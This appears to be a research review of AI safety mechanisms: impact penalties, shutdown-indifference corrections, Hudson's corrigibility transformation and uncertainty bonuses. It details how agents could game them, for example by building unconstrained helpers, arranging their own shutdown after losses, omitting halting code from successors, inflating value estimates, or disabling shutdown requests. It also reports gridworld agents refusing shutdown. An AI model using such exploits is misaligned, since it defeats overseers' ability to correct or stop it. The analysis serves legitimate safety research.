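With the stepwise baseline, the agent avoids the penalty entirely. It first assembles the helper without legs. The agent could still walk straight to the red button, so its attainable value is unchanged and the penalty is zero. It then programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and after that to pursue the agent's goal without limits. Next it attaches the legs and switches the helper on. The penalty is still zero, because the helper's two idle turns leave the agent free to reach the red button as quickly as before. From then on the agent does nothing, which is also its baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

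Comparing longer futures does not necessarily close this loophole. The agent can program the helper to protect the agent's access to the red button as long as the agent behaves as it would in the imagined futures, and to act freely otherwise. This trick fails if the agent does nothing in the imagined futures, because its real behaviour then looks the same as its imagined behaviour. In that case, the penalty works like the do-nothing baseline from the moment the helper exists.

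The do-nothing baseline is harder to evade. If the penalty applies to gains in attainable value, the agent must stay at least eight squares from the red button, which rules out the short corridor to the blue button and leaves a long, winding route. The helper can take the short corridor, right past the red button, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do, and the agent is still far away. This works only if the agent gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the agent could have the red button pressed within a turn, and its attainable value would rise. The helper also has to avoid heading for the red button, because the agent could then expect the red reward just by waiting. Armstrong describes the result as a weaker constraint, since the penalty now limits only what the helper does and not everything it could do.

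A helper is less useful for lowering penalties on losses. If the agent has to give its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for that, unless the helper obeys its orders. Armstrong therefore concluded that helpers undermine AUP much more than relative reachability. Naiff and Goel agree, but point out that greater power weakens reachability penalties too, since a powerful agent can do great damage without losing its own options.

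In the post's comments, one defender of AUP replied that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments, and that impact measures don't need a theory of who is responsible for an effect. The first point is true of the Game of Life results, but it doesn't answer the counterexample, because the loophole appears only when an agent is capable enough to build a helper. Another objection is that a suitable auxiliary goal would penalize the agent for creating the helper. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answers that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which may be impossible. The penalty for creating the helper would also have to exceed the penalties the agent avoids by having one.

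*Towards a New Impact Measure* had already listed several ways to game AUP. For example, the agent could build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it observations that keep every auxiliary goal exactly as attainable as before. The agent could also delay its impact until after the period that the penalty covers. As a defence, the post proposes forbidding any action that doesn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This rule would probably stop the agent in Armstrong's grid from building a helper, because building one brings it no closer to the blue button than waiting does. But the rule would also forbid the first steps of the long, safe route, which lead away from the blue button, and the post concedes that it may be too strict. The rule also relies on the agent's own forecasts of what it could attain, so an agent that distorts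 its model could evade both the rule and the penalty.

Armstrong worked out the helper's programs by hand, and no agent discovered them. With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to satisfy many constraints at once. Armstrong answers that a capable agent has more ways to satisfy them and only needs to reduce its penalty, not eliminate it.

### Restricting its own options

An agent can lower the penalty without a helper by restricting its own movements. Armstrong points out that if the agent could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could go down the short corridor without ever being able to reach the red button quickly. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) develops this idea in a similar grid. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red button, while the long route takes 46 steps and stays at least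 7 squares away from it. The robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button.

Suppose the value of the red button falls by 10% for each step needed to reach it. At 7 squares away, the robot's attainable value is 0.48. On the short route, this value rises to 0.73 and then falls back to 0.48. AUP penalises changes in both directions, so the total penalty is 0.50. If the robot first blocks itself permanently from moving south, its attainable value drops from 0.48 to 0 and stays there, so the total penalty is only 0.48. The penalty is even smaller in the original example, where the block is temporary.

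An agent that gives something up to limit its own later choices is called time-inconsistent. It usually does this to keep its later self from giving in to temptation, as when someone locks away the biscuits. This robot would never have gone to the red button anyway, and it restricts itself only to change the counterfactual in its penalty. The same trick works against the starting-state and do-nothing baselines, where the robot gains by making sure it cannot reach the red button sooner than it could at the start.

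One commenter, who accepted the problem, noted that such restrictions can be desirable, because an agent that gains only the narrow ability its task requires, rather than general power, is doing what AUP's designers want. That is true if the restriction is permanent and real, but a robot that disables its steering for eight turns and then recovers it has the same power as before.

In both grids the agent's beliefs are true throughout. A perfect simulator would calculate the same penalty, so better information would not help and designers would have to change the formula. But with the unexamined sprinkler switch and the undiscovered cupboard, the agent escapes the penalty only because it does not know something. The observation device is a mixed case because the agent correctly predicts what the device will show it, but its auxiliary goals are defined over observations. Goals defined over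 the state of the world would not be affected.

Penalties that don't depend on what the agent could do, such as the one with billions of variables, give the agent no reason to restrict itself. Naiff and Goel note that the agent also can't evade them by building a helper. But these penalties depend entirely on the agent's forecasts of the world, so a designer who uses them to avoid the problem of counterfactual options relies more heavily on the agent's beliefs.

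### Belief-AUP

AUP in its usual form assumes that the agent can see the state of the world. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends it to agents that can't. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. The setting is a game in which an assistant makes an observation and forms a belief b about the hidden state. It then sends the human a message and makes one of three moves: act immediately, which disables the off switch; wait for approval; or shut itself down. If it waits, the human replies ON or OFF. The belief b′ is what the assistant believes after its move and her reply. Given k auxiliary utilities u₁ to uₖ, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

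BeliefAUP = (1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|,

where E_b[uᵢ] is the average of uᵢ over the possible states, weighted by b.

The baseline is an imaginary action that leaves the state as it is, so the baseline belief is b itself. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's post had suggested using the previous state as the baseline. Armstrong replied that this would give wrong results for rewards that vary with time and would not prevent the agent from building a helper. In the sushi restaurant, for instance, an agent with this baseline would be penalized for the conveyor belt's movement.

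Belief-AUP is the fourth of five "utility heads", or separate scores, that Nayebi adds together with decreasing weights:

| Head | What it scores |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down unasked |
| 2. Switch access | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4. Caution | Minus BeliefAUP |
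| 5. Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

The gaps between the weights are meant to be large enough that better task performance can never make up for disobedience, a lie or a side effect. Nayebi's first theorem is that the best policy in a single round always waits, tells the truth, incurs no impact penalty and only then pursues the task.

The second head has a flaw unrelated to beliefs. Nayebi counts the switch as working if the assistant reaches a shutdown state after waiting and receiving OFF, but defines shutdown states to include every state the assistant can reach that way. The switch therefore counts as working even when it is broken, and the second head is always zero. In practice, the first head protects the switch by rewarding the assistant for waiting.

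The fourth head penalises learning as well as impact, because b′ incorporates the human's reply. Suppose one auxiliary utility is 1 if a backup of some files is intact, and the assistant believes with 70% probability that it is. Nothing in the game affects the backup, but the human can see it. She replies ON 90% of the time if it is intact and 20% of the time if it isn't. An ON raises the assistant's probability to 91% and an OFF lowers it to 23%, so the expected penalty on this utility is 0.29. If she always replied ON, the penalty would be 0. Any penalty on the absolute change in belief has this problem, since the assistant can lower the expected penalty by learning less.

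The first head already makes the assistant wait, so it can only choose its message, and the fourth head outweighs the task in that choice. Among truthful messages, the assistant therefore prefers those that make her reply less informative, for example by leaving out whatever would prompt her to check the backup. Nayebi notes that a truthful message can omit crucial information and relies on the fourth head as a further safeguard, but here that head would encourage the omission. The proof also assumes that some truthful message always brings the penalty to zero, but none does if her replies are always informative.

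A designer could calculate b′ before the reply arrives. Learning would then incur no penalty, but neither would flipping the sprinkler switch, since the assistant's expectations would be the same before and after. The designer could instead calculate the change in uᵢ separately for each possible state and then average the absolute changes. This penalizes the sprinklers in full and doesn't penalize news about the backup, but it still relies on the agent's model to predict what each action does.

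### How much error the guarantees allow

In practice, designers would have to train the heads from data, and the trained versions would contain errors. Nayebi's second theorem bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or incurs any impact penalty in a single round:

P(failure) ≤ C (ε_ctrl + 4 ε_model).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned total utility on any history, ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, and C depends on the gaps between the weights.

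The theorem measures ε_ctrl by the true utility, and so assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. A policy that scores almost perfectly on the true utility rarely fails, however bad the learned estimate is. A trained agent scores well on the learned estimate instead. The proof can be repaired for such an agent, with 2ε_model in place of 4ε_model, but the usefulness of the guarantee then depends on the size of ε_model.

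The guarantee requires a very accurate impact estimate. Suppose that only this estimate is wrong, by at most δ on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the guarantee must cover impacts of c or more. The bound on the failure rate is then always above 2δ/c. To guarantee a failure rate under 1% for impacts of 0.1 or more, the estimate must be within 0.0005 of the truth on every possible history.

If such a bound held, it would protect against an agent that searches for errors, since it covers every history the agent could find. But testing on samples can't establish it. Nayebi's abstract states the guarantee in terms of mean-squared error, which is an average, while the theorem needs the maximum. Suppose the estimate is exact except on one history in a million, where it is wrong by 0.5. The mean-squared error is 0.00000025, which would look excellent in any test, but an agent that can bring about that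 history on purpose gets the 0.5 error every time. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk of reward hacking lies in the quality of the data and evaluations. An agent that optimises against the estimate makes this problem harder, because it produces histories that the training data did not cover.

The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per round. It requires each safety margin to exceed the most that a change in one round could affect all later rounds. Nayebi says suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 when the smallest impact to be caught is 1, the largest possible. But the first three weights have to grow along with the fourth, and the four together are always more than 4.5 times the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, meaning a reward one round away counts for less than a tenth of its value. Nayebi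 suggests clipping rewards (capping their size) for more far-sighted agents, but this also shrinks the safety margins. The bound on failure also grows by a factor of at least 1/γ with each extra round. Over ten rounds with γ below 0.1, this growth multiplies the error by more than a billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an agent that plans ahead.

Nayebi proposes measuring the impact of today's language models as a distance in latent space, the space of a network's internal numerical representations. This takes little compute because it needs only a single pass through the network, but it makes the penalty depend on how the model represents the world as well as on what it believes. Halving the scale of every representation would halve the penalty without changing anything outside the network.

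Training could produce such distortions without any planning by the model. If the penalty is part of the training objective and training can alter the representations, it can reduce the penalty by making the representations of an intact vase and a broken one more similar. The task discourages this only where it requires the model to tell the two apart, and side effects often don't matter to the task. Each training update could also invalidate an error bound that held before it. Nayebi writes that latent distances work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but reports no experiments. The early gridworld tests of relative reachability and AUP could not have revealed this problem, because their agents worked directly with the states of small grids and had no learned representations to distort.

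## How can an agent exploit a correction meant to make it indifferent to shutdown?

An impact penalty compares two forecasts of the world, while an indifference correction compares two forecasts of the agent's own score, one for continuing and one for being shut down. An agent can exploit the correction by distorting either forecast. Even if all its beliefs are accurate, it can exploit the correction by arranging to be shut down when things are going badly.

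### Deriving the correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models shutdown in three steps. The agent takes an action a, makes an observation that includes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The utility function U_N scores normal operation, and U_S scores shutting down safely. The agent should shut down after a press, neither prevent nor provoke a press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise maximise U_N.

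A fixed reward for shutting down does not achieve this. If it is too low, the agent will pay to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will pay to bring one about. An agent that can't reach the button might then do deliberate harm until the programmers press it. No constant stays right for long either, because an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has gained a reason to protect itself from the button. The correction therefore has to follow the agent's expectations. Soares and colleagues score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S + f(a) if somebody does, and they choose f so that both cases have the same expected value whatever the agent does:

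f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

After a press, f(a) is already settled, so only U_S can affect the final action and the agent shuts down. Before that, let q be the probability of a press. The expected score of action a is

(1 − q) E[U_N | no press; a] + q ( E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) ) = E[U_N | no press; a].

The probability q cancels, so the agent gains nothing from raising or lowering q itself. But the remaining expression is the score of an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

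### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. If the agent just watches, whether the button is pressed is independent of the coin, so E[U_N | no press] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

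The agent believes throughout that the coin is fair. The correction uses a conditional expectation, and building the arm changes the condition from an event unrelated to the coin to one that guarantees heads. When tails comes up, the correction rewards the agent as if it had been on track to score 10 points. A perfect predictive model would compute the same figure, so the fault is in the formula, not its inputs.

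The preferred outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 500 points and a 1% chance of 1,000. If it makes sure that every loss triggers the button, it values the gamble at 1,000. An agent with no access to its button could commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that people shut it down. The agent can also have a reason to prevent a press. If an arm already presses the button on heads, an unpressed button means tails and is worth 0, so the agent gains 5 by removing the arm. Soares and colleagues warn that, similarly, if people would shut the agent down after an event that is very good news according to U_N, the agent has a reason to change those people.

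### The counterfactual repair

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might prevent it. A commenter called Karl proposed a way to do this in reply to *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, the post in which So8res (2014), the forum name of Nate Soares, announced the paper. In Karl's version, after a press, the agent receives what it could have earned under U_N by carrying on from the same observation. If the arm presses the button on tails, carrying on would have earned 0, so the agent receives 0. The arm is then worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent won't build it if building it lowers utility at all.

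The same rule applies after a setback. If a flood cuts the cleaning robot's forecast for finishing the floor from 40 points to 12, and being switched off is still worth 5, the correction falls from 35 to 7. The robot then expects 12 points whether it keeps working or is switched off, so it gains nothing by having itself switched off.

The repair works only if the counterfactual keeps the coin's actual result. So8res proposed a version that overwrites the button's state by causal intervention but averages over what the agent might have observed. If the coin lands tails and the button is pressed, the agent then receives the average value of 5. The arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, leaving out shutdown terms that add equally to both options. The agent would still build any arm if building it reduced the value by less than 2.5. So8res thought this version seemed to meet all the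 requirements, but expected it to have some undesirable properties.

Armstrong found a different problem in the same discussion. Suppose someone offers the agent a deal: give up 1 point now and receive 2 if the button is not pressed. The programmers are certain to press it, so the agent would lose the point. The agent refuses if the payout depends on the physical button, because it can see that it would lose. But if the payout depends on the variable that the agent's own formula overwrites, the agent imagines a world where that variable is set to "not pressed", calculates a gain of 1 point there, and accepts. So8res agreed that this made the agent vulnerable to blackmail and called the obvious patch "horribly hacky".

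### Bets and successors

Karl described the repaired agent as choosing its first action as if it would keep pursuing U_N even after a press, so it plans as if shutdown could never interrupt its work. Suppose the cleaning robot can strip the old wax from a floor, which is worth 10 points if it also reseals the floor by evening and −5 if it leaves the job half done. With a 90% chance of shutdown at noon, the job is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. The robot values it at 10, because the correction will give it credit for a finished floor even if nobody finishes it.

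No adjustment can make the agent bet sensibly again on whether someone will press its shutdown button while keeping it indifferent to the press. Suppose the agent gains 1 point from a bet if nobody presses the button and loses 1 point if somebody does. If q is the probability of a press, the bet's expected value is 1 − 2q, so a sensible agent accepts when q is below one half. Once it has accepted, each fall of ten percentage points in q raises the bet's expected value by 0.2 points, which gives the agent a reason to prevent a press. An agent without that reason must value the bet the same whatever q is, so it makes the same choice whether the chance of a press is 1% or 99%.

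The 2015 correction keeps the agent indifferent to shutdown but makes it bet badly. The agent will risk 100 points to win 1 by betting that nobody will press the button, however likely a press is. Karl's agent would decline that bet if a press were likely, because its counterfactual keeps the observed press and so counts the loss. For the same reason, holding such a bet gives Karl's agent an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed.

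Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, treat this kind of betting as a tool, which they call effective disbelief. They prove that if an agent can't influence an event's probability and gets the same fixed reward whenever the event occurs, it acts as if the event were impossible. Designers might want this when an agent should ignore some possibility, but it is undesirable in an agent that handles machinery people may need to stop.

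The correction also gives the agent no reason to keep its successors interruptible. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines halt when someone presses the button lowers U_N by 0.1 points, and that a failure to halt lowers U_S by 1,000. If the agent leaves out the halting code, E[U_S | press; a] falls by 1,000, and f(a) rises by 1,000.1 to compensate. The agent's total score is then 0.1 points higher even if someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would accept any loss under U_S, however large, for any gain under U_N. They thought this problem would be harder to fix than managing the news, because compensating the agent for lost shutdown value is central to how the correction works.

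The commenter lackofcheese proposed that the agent choose its first action as if it would have to shut down with a fixed probability p, whatever the real probability. With p at 10%, writing the halting code loses the agent 0.09 points and gains it 100, so the agent writes it. The commenter also noted that larger stakes under U_N more easily outweigh the shutdown term, and that these high-stakes cases are also the most dangerous. For example, an agent convinced that it must take over the world to save it might judge that interruptible helpers are not worth the risk.

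Some researchers nevertheless regard the narrow problem as solved, meaning that an agent can be switched from one goal to another at any moment without having a reason to control the switch. They are right about the coin example, as long as the correction reflects the agent's actual circumstances at the moment of the press. But that settles only which expectation to use, and somebody still has to compute it. So8res called the dependence on one particular agent's expectations "weird/brittle". He guessed that a second agent, rewarded according to the first agent's expectations, would probably have an incentive to exploit known errors in them.

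### Corrective rewards and whose model computes them

The same idea covers any change of goal. As Stuart_Armstrong (2017) puts it in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, the agent should receive the difference between two expected values, one for its old reward and policy and one for the new, both according to its own valuation. Armstrong and O'Rourke write this corrective reward as

C = W(π, R, h) − W(π′, R′, h),

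where R and π are the old reward and policy, R′ and π′ are the new ones, h is the history at the moment of the change, and W is the agent's estimate of future reward. The agent receives C once, just after the change. It then expects W(new) + C, which is W(old). Before the change it therefore acts as if the old reward would last for ever, and afterwards C is in the past and only the new reward matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove both claims for the case where W is the true expected value. Their example is a robot that would otherwise hand out age wristbands too freely so that it could sell more drinks later.

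Sometimes the correction is zero, so the agent has nothing to inflate. If people override an agent's action without changing its reward, a Q-learning agent needs no correction, because it updates its estimates using the best next action, whichever action it actually takes. Sarsa, a related algorithm, learns from the action the agent actually takes, so an override would distort what it learns. Its correction is αγ times the difference in estimated value between the action the agent would have taken and the one it was made to take, where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and values of 10 and 4, the correction is 0.54.

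Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. Where its model differs from the truth, they say designers must compute the correction in the agent's model. Suppose the agent expects 6 from its old reward and 4 from the new one. A correction of 2 leaves it indifferent. If a better-informed outsider expects 3 from the new reward and sets the correction at 3, the agent expects 7 with the change and 6 without it, so it tries to bring the change about. An outside forecast creates an incentive like this wherever it disagrees with the agent's, but if designers use the agent's own forecast, the agent may be able to influence it.

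The table shows what that influence could be worth, using the same invented values of 6 and 4. In every row, the new reward actually delivers 4.

| Estimator at the moment of the change | Old value | New value | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Old value inflated | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| New value deflated | 6 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Both raised by 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

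An agent that inflates its estimate of the old reward from 6 to 9 raises its total from 6 to 9 without achieving anything more. It also has a reason to provoke the change, because it currently estimates that carrying on is worth only 6. General optimism, as in the last row, doesn't benefit the agent because the two errors cancel.

This exploit can't happen within Armstrong and O'Rourke's proofs, where the value of each history is fixed. It becomes possible when designers replace those fixed values with a learned estimator that the agent's behaviour can alter, then use the altered estimator to compute the compensatory reward. Judging the change with the agent's present estimator would prevent this exploit. Experience can later correct the estimate of the new reward, but not that of the old one, which the agent no longer pursues.

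Armstrong and O'Rourke point out another instability, which is that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. The total is always the old value of 6, however well or badly the agent later does on the new reward, so it has no incentive to keep the correction in place. (This can't apply to an agent that simply gives up the reward the correction adds, since it would lose 2 points here.) They suggest subtracting only 1 − ε times the new value, for a small ε. The total then becomes 6 + 4ε, which gives the agent a slight reason to value the new reward and also a slight reason to prepare for it early.

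### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, replaces the imagined world without a press by an option the agent really has. At every step the agent chooses a base action, such as a direction to move, and also whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through designated channels. An update can be a shutdown or a change of goal, and refusing costs nothing. A predictor, called the critic, estimates Q(s, a, refuse), the total discounted reward under the original goal if the agent takes action a in state s and refuses updates. That prediction becomes the reward whether or not the agent refuses:

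reward = Q(s, a, refuse), plus a bonus δ if the agent accepts.

Unlike the off-switch game, in which an agent defers because it is unsure what people want, this works for nearly any original goal.

Hudson illustrates the idea with an agent that must cross a tile which may request its shutdown. The agent can go straight to its target or first detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 32 points and each step reduces its value by 5%. The direct route takes 10 steps, the detour takes 16, and the tile requests shutdown 90% of the time. With a bonus of 8, the plans compare as follows.

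| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour, refuse | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Detour, accept | 14.1 | 22.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent's best plan is to refuse shutdown. If designers only removed the option to refuse, the agent would take the detour. Under the transformed goal, its best plan is to go straight to the target and accept shutdown if asked.

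The coin trick also fails. An agent that plans to refuse would get 10 on heads and 0 on tails with or without the arm, so the arm is worth 5. Refusing is the agent's own action and gives no information about the coin. The bets are still a problem, however. The robot would still strip the wax from the floor, because its reward assumes that it will refuse to stop at noon. Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance under the original goal up to the first update request, but this guarantee doesn't cover the half-finished floor.

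Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its successors, and penalises it for creating any that are not corrigible. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one, but it applies only to a known list of actions. Hudson does not give a general definition of which actions create a new agent, and attempts to penalise AUP agents for building helpers have the same gap.

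### Two gridworld experiments

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile shut it down 90% of the time. Only one tile was a designated channel, whose requests the agent could refuse. Each tile had a button that disabled it. The agent was meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept a request from the designated one. Hudson trained five kinds of agent 64 times each, first on 512 demonstrations of taking an efficient route and refusing shutdown, then on 1,024 of the agent's own episodes.

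| Agent | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, only designated tile active | Reached goal, only undesignated tile active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 8% | 98% |
| Small reward for shutdown (2) | 6% | 8% | 97% |
| Large reward for shutdown (128) | 9% | 9% | 98% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 2% | 63% |
| Transformed | 89% | 92% | 100% |

Since requests came only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly all of them. As the theory predicts, the agents that could not refuse often pressed the button that disabled the designated channel. In the two settings where that channel was active, they did so in 63% and 80% of runs.

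The agents offered the large reward still refused shutdown in at least three quarters of runs, even though accepting it would have earned them 128 points, four times the value of the goal. In theory they should have stepped back onto the tile until a request came. Evidently 1,024 episodes were too few to overcome demonstrations in which every request was refused. So the comparison partly measures how quickly each reward changes a habit, and the low figures for the other agents don't show what they would do after full training.

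The second experiment tested changes to an agent's goal. The agent earned a point for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. When it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, there was a 90% chance of an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Hudson ran the experiment with fruit on about three fifths, two fifths and one fifth of the tiles. Transformed agents accepted 98%, 98% and 95% of updates respectively, while standard agents accepted about 5% and refused nearly all the rest. Agents that could not refuse updates avoided supervision. They picked between 0.3 and 0.7 supervised fruits on average, compared with nearly 8 for standard agents, and also picked fewer ripe fruits. Agents given a large reward for updates came closest to the transformed agents, accepting 96%, 88% and 74%, but they often passed over a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one.

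Both experiments support the claim about incentives towards the update channel. Neither gave the agent a way to tamper with its critic, so they don't test whether it would game the predictions that now make up its reward.

### What keeps the predictions accurate

The transformed agent learns to accept updates, so it stops producing evidence about what happens when it refuses them. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing have the same outcome, so Hudson trains the predictions for both on the same experience. But when an update arrives and the agent accepts it, the agent never sees what refusing would have led to. Hudson therefore suggests making the accepting action fail some of the time, so that the agent occasionally refuses even though it chose to accept. An earlier post on the method, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, says some refusal is necessary to tie the predictions to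 reality, and conjectures that its frequency could fall to zero over time.

Evidence would be scarce long before then. If requests arrive in 1% of steps and 1% of them are refused, only one step in 10,000 provides evidence about the effects of a refusal. Those steps are also unlike the rest, because people tend to request a shutdown when something has gone wrong. The forced refusals are also a hazard, though a small one if each is independent. At a refusal rate of 1%, the chance that three requests in a row all fail is one in a million.

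The agent's incentives depend on refusal working, or at least on the critic predicting that it works. People may respond to a refusal by unplugging the agent. Suppose a refused request in the example above still ends in shutdown 40% of the time. The direct route is then worth 19.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 12.3 to an agent that refuses, less than the 14.1 for the detour. The detour is worth more whenever more than about 29% of refusals fail. With the bonus added to both, the best plan is to disable the shutdown requests and then "accept" any that come. To address this, the post proposes predicting the reward on condition that the refusal succeeds. This brings back a conditional expectation like the one behind the coin trick, although the post argues that it does little harm as long as refusals almost always succeed.

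An agent that can prevent updates without losing reward has no reason not to, since the transformed reward discourages prevention only when it would lose the agent some reward. Hudson proposes building the update channels so that disrupting them always loses the agent at least a little reward.

### What myopia contributes

The transformed agent is myopic, meaning that its discount factor is zero and it cares only about the reward for its current action. This removes the general reason to preserve a goal for later use. Myopia would not be enough without the option to refuse. If a myopic agent's reward is its predicted long-run score, it still prefers actions that prevent updates, because they raise the prediction.

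Myopia also protects the critic. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so if it decides to tamper with the critic, the untampered critic sets the reward for that decision. An agent that inflated a prediction from 6 to 9 could receive the extra 3 points only at a later step, to which it gives no weight. Hudson proves that this protection holds even if training mistakenly leads the agent to value the reward itself instead of the behaviour it was supposed to mark. Corrective rewards lack this protection, since an agent that plans ahead can distort its estimates now to gain reward when the change comes.

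The timing doesn't correct errors that are already in the critic. Suppose an action is really worth 5 but the critic puts it at 25. The agent prefers it to the direct route at 19.2 and receives the 25 however bad the outcome is. Retraining the critic on actual outcomes will correct such errors where the outcomes are visible, but errors about refused requests may last a long time. Hudson also recommends that the agent's policy and its critic share most of one neural network, so that the predictions reflect what the policy "knows". The training algorithm treats the predictions as fixed numbers when it adjusts the policy, so it doesn't push them upwards. But each adjustment changes layers that the critic also uses, which may shift the predictions by accident.

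If training rewards the critic for accuracy, it may also learn to make predictions that steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes a zero-sum contest between two critics, which keeps the reward for accuracy and makes both neutral about what the agent does.

All of this requires the agent to actually be myopic. Hudson considers myopia at least as plausible a default for a trained network as long-term goals, but doesn't claim to be certain what training produces. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* lists as one of the method's biggest limitations the further assumption that the agent follows causal decision theory, choosing each action only for what that action causes. A commenter objected that language models can reason in other ways, and that training shapes a whole policy rather than single decisions. An agent that chose between policies could find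 it worthwhile to inflate predictions habitually, since each act of tampering would raise the rewards for the choices after it, even though no single act would be worthwhile on its own.

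## What goes wrong when safety depends on the agent's uncertainty?

Unlike indifference corrections, which try to make an agent neutral about shutdown, uncertainty terms depend on what the agent doesn't know. Designers can reward an agent for exploring what it can't yet predict, penalise it for acting where its model is unreliable, or leave it unsure what people want so that it has a reason to ask them. Each use creates a different incentive, but in all of them the agent's uncertainty falls whenever it learns something. A change in the term may therefore come from learning that makes the agent's beliefs more accurate, and not only from gaming.

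### Rewarding surprise and doubt

A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for prediction error, the gap between what it expected to observe and what it observed. The bonus should shrink as the agent learns to predict its surroundings, but it doesn't shrink if what the agent observes is random. For example, an agent watching a television that shows random images can never predict the next one, so it can collect the bonus indefinitely without learning anything.

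Burda, Edwards and colleagues demonstrated this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel. Agents that sought prediction error then learned to solve the maze much more slowly. Later methods changed what the bonus measures. In random network distillation, the agent predicts the output of a second, fixed network that processes the same image. That output is always the same for a given image, so the image stops earning a bonus once the agent has seen it often enough. A screen that never repeated itself could still keep earning one.

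Another method trains several models and rewards the agent where they disagree. For a yes-or-no event, let pᵢ be the probability that model i gives and p̄ the average over the models. The total uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

If two models give an event probabilities of 10% and 90%, the total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.09 from the randomness each model predicts and 0.16 from their disagreement. If both give 50%, the total is still 0.25, but none of it comes from disagreement. Well-trained models all learn that the television is random, so it earns no bonus. A bonus for disagreement tracks actual learning more closely than one for raw surprise, because more evidence can resolve disagreement but not the randomness of a coin toss.

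A bonus on entropy fails in a different way. Suppose the cleaning robot finds a stack of papers on the floor. Clearing them is worth +4 if their owner wants them gone and −5 if she wants to keep them, and leaving them is worth 0. The robot is 60% sure she wants them gone. If it clears them at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. If it asks first, it clears them only when she agrees, so the expected value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

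A designer who wants the robot to stay uncertain about her wishes might give it 3 points for each bit of entropy in its belief about them. When the robot is 60% sure that she wants the papers cleared, the entropy is 0.97 bits, which earns 2.9 points. Asking her would lose those points, because her answer would reduce the entropy to zero. Clearing the papers without asking is now worth 3.3 points, provided that nobody tells the robot afterwards whether it was right, while asking is still worth 2.4. The robot therefore doesn't ask. It stays uncertain, as the designer intended, but 40% of the time it throws away papers she wanted.

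### Penalising disagreement between models

Disagreement between models can also serve as a penalty. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find plans that the model overrates. To counter this, designers can train an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random settings, and score each plan by its average predicted reward minus a multiple of the spread between the predictions.

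Penalizing disagreement among the models guards against errors that only some of them make. Suppose a plan would really lose 5 points, and four models predict 0 while a fifth predicts 20. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 8, so subtracting the standard deviation lowers the score to −4. If all five models wrongly predict 10 instead, the standard deviation is zero and the plan scores 10. The planner then prefers it to a plan that all five correctly predict will gain 5.

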